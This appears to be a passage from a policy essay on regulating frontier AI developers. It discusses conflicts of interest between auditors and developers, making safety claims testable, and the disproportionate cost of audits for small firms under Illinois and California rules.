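Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. But the auditor still depends on the developer, which chooses it, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. An audit firm with four clients that pay equal fees may lose a quarter of its income if it offends one of them.

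Brundage and colleagues propose limits on moving between auditors and developers, public disclosure of the terms of each audit, and a body that inspects the auditors. They say that from level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company should pay the auditor. Illinois already charges large developers a share of what the law costs to administer, so the state could arrange this by collecting audit fees in the same way and assigning the auditors itself.

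No regulator can disprove "safety is central to how we train", and American consumer law generally tolerates boasts that are too vague to test. "We align our models with RLHF" is specific enough to test, but it is usually true. Lawmakers could require any developer that cites a training technique as a safety measure to disclose how much of the data concerned harm, how the finished model did in a test, and what result would have delayed the release. Each answer would be specific enough to be false, so a regulator could penalise a lie. A developer that had done none of this work could still avoid the rule by dropping the safety claim, but then the claim would at least no longer mislead its customers.

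### Do disclosure rules favour large firms?

An audit costs roughly the same whatever the company's revenue. A $1 million level 2 audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company just large enough to fall under the Illinois requirement, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $5 million. If every developer had to pay for an audit, some careful small firms would leave the market and the leading laboratories would face less competition.

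The state laws avoid most of this burden by exempting small firms from the expensive duties. In California, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold has to publish little more than a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But the exemptions for small firms create the first of the gaps, and lowering the thresholds to close it would bring back the burden.

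Requiring evidence only from developers that want customers to rely on their safety work would ease this conflict. A start-up that said nothing about safety, or admitted that it hadn't tested its model, would need no auditor. A developer that made a modest claim would need only modest evidence. FTC law already works much like this.

Small developers that can't afford an audit could still lose business to rivals that can, even if they are just as careful. Public funding for basic tests would help, and so would automation, which Brundage and colleagues think could lower the cost of audits. A rule based on claims also wouldn't cover a developer that has a dangerous model but makes no claims about it, so regulators would still need to require testing and disclosure from all developers of the most capable models.
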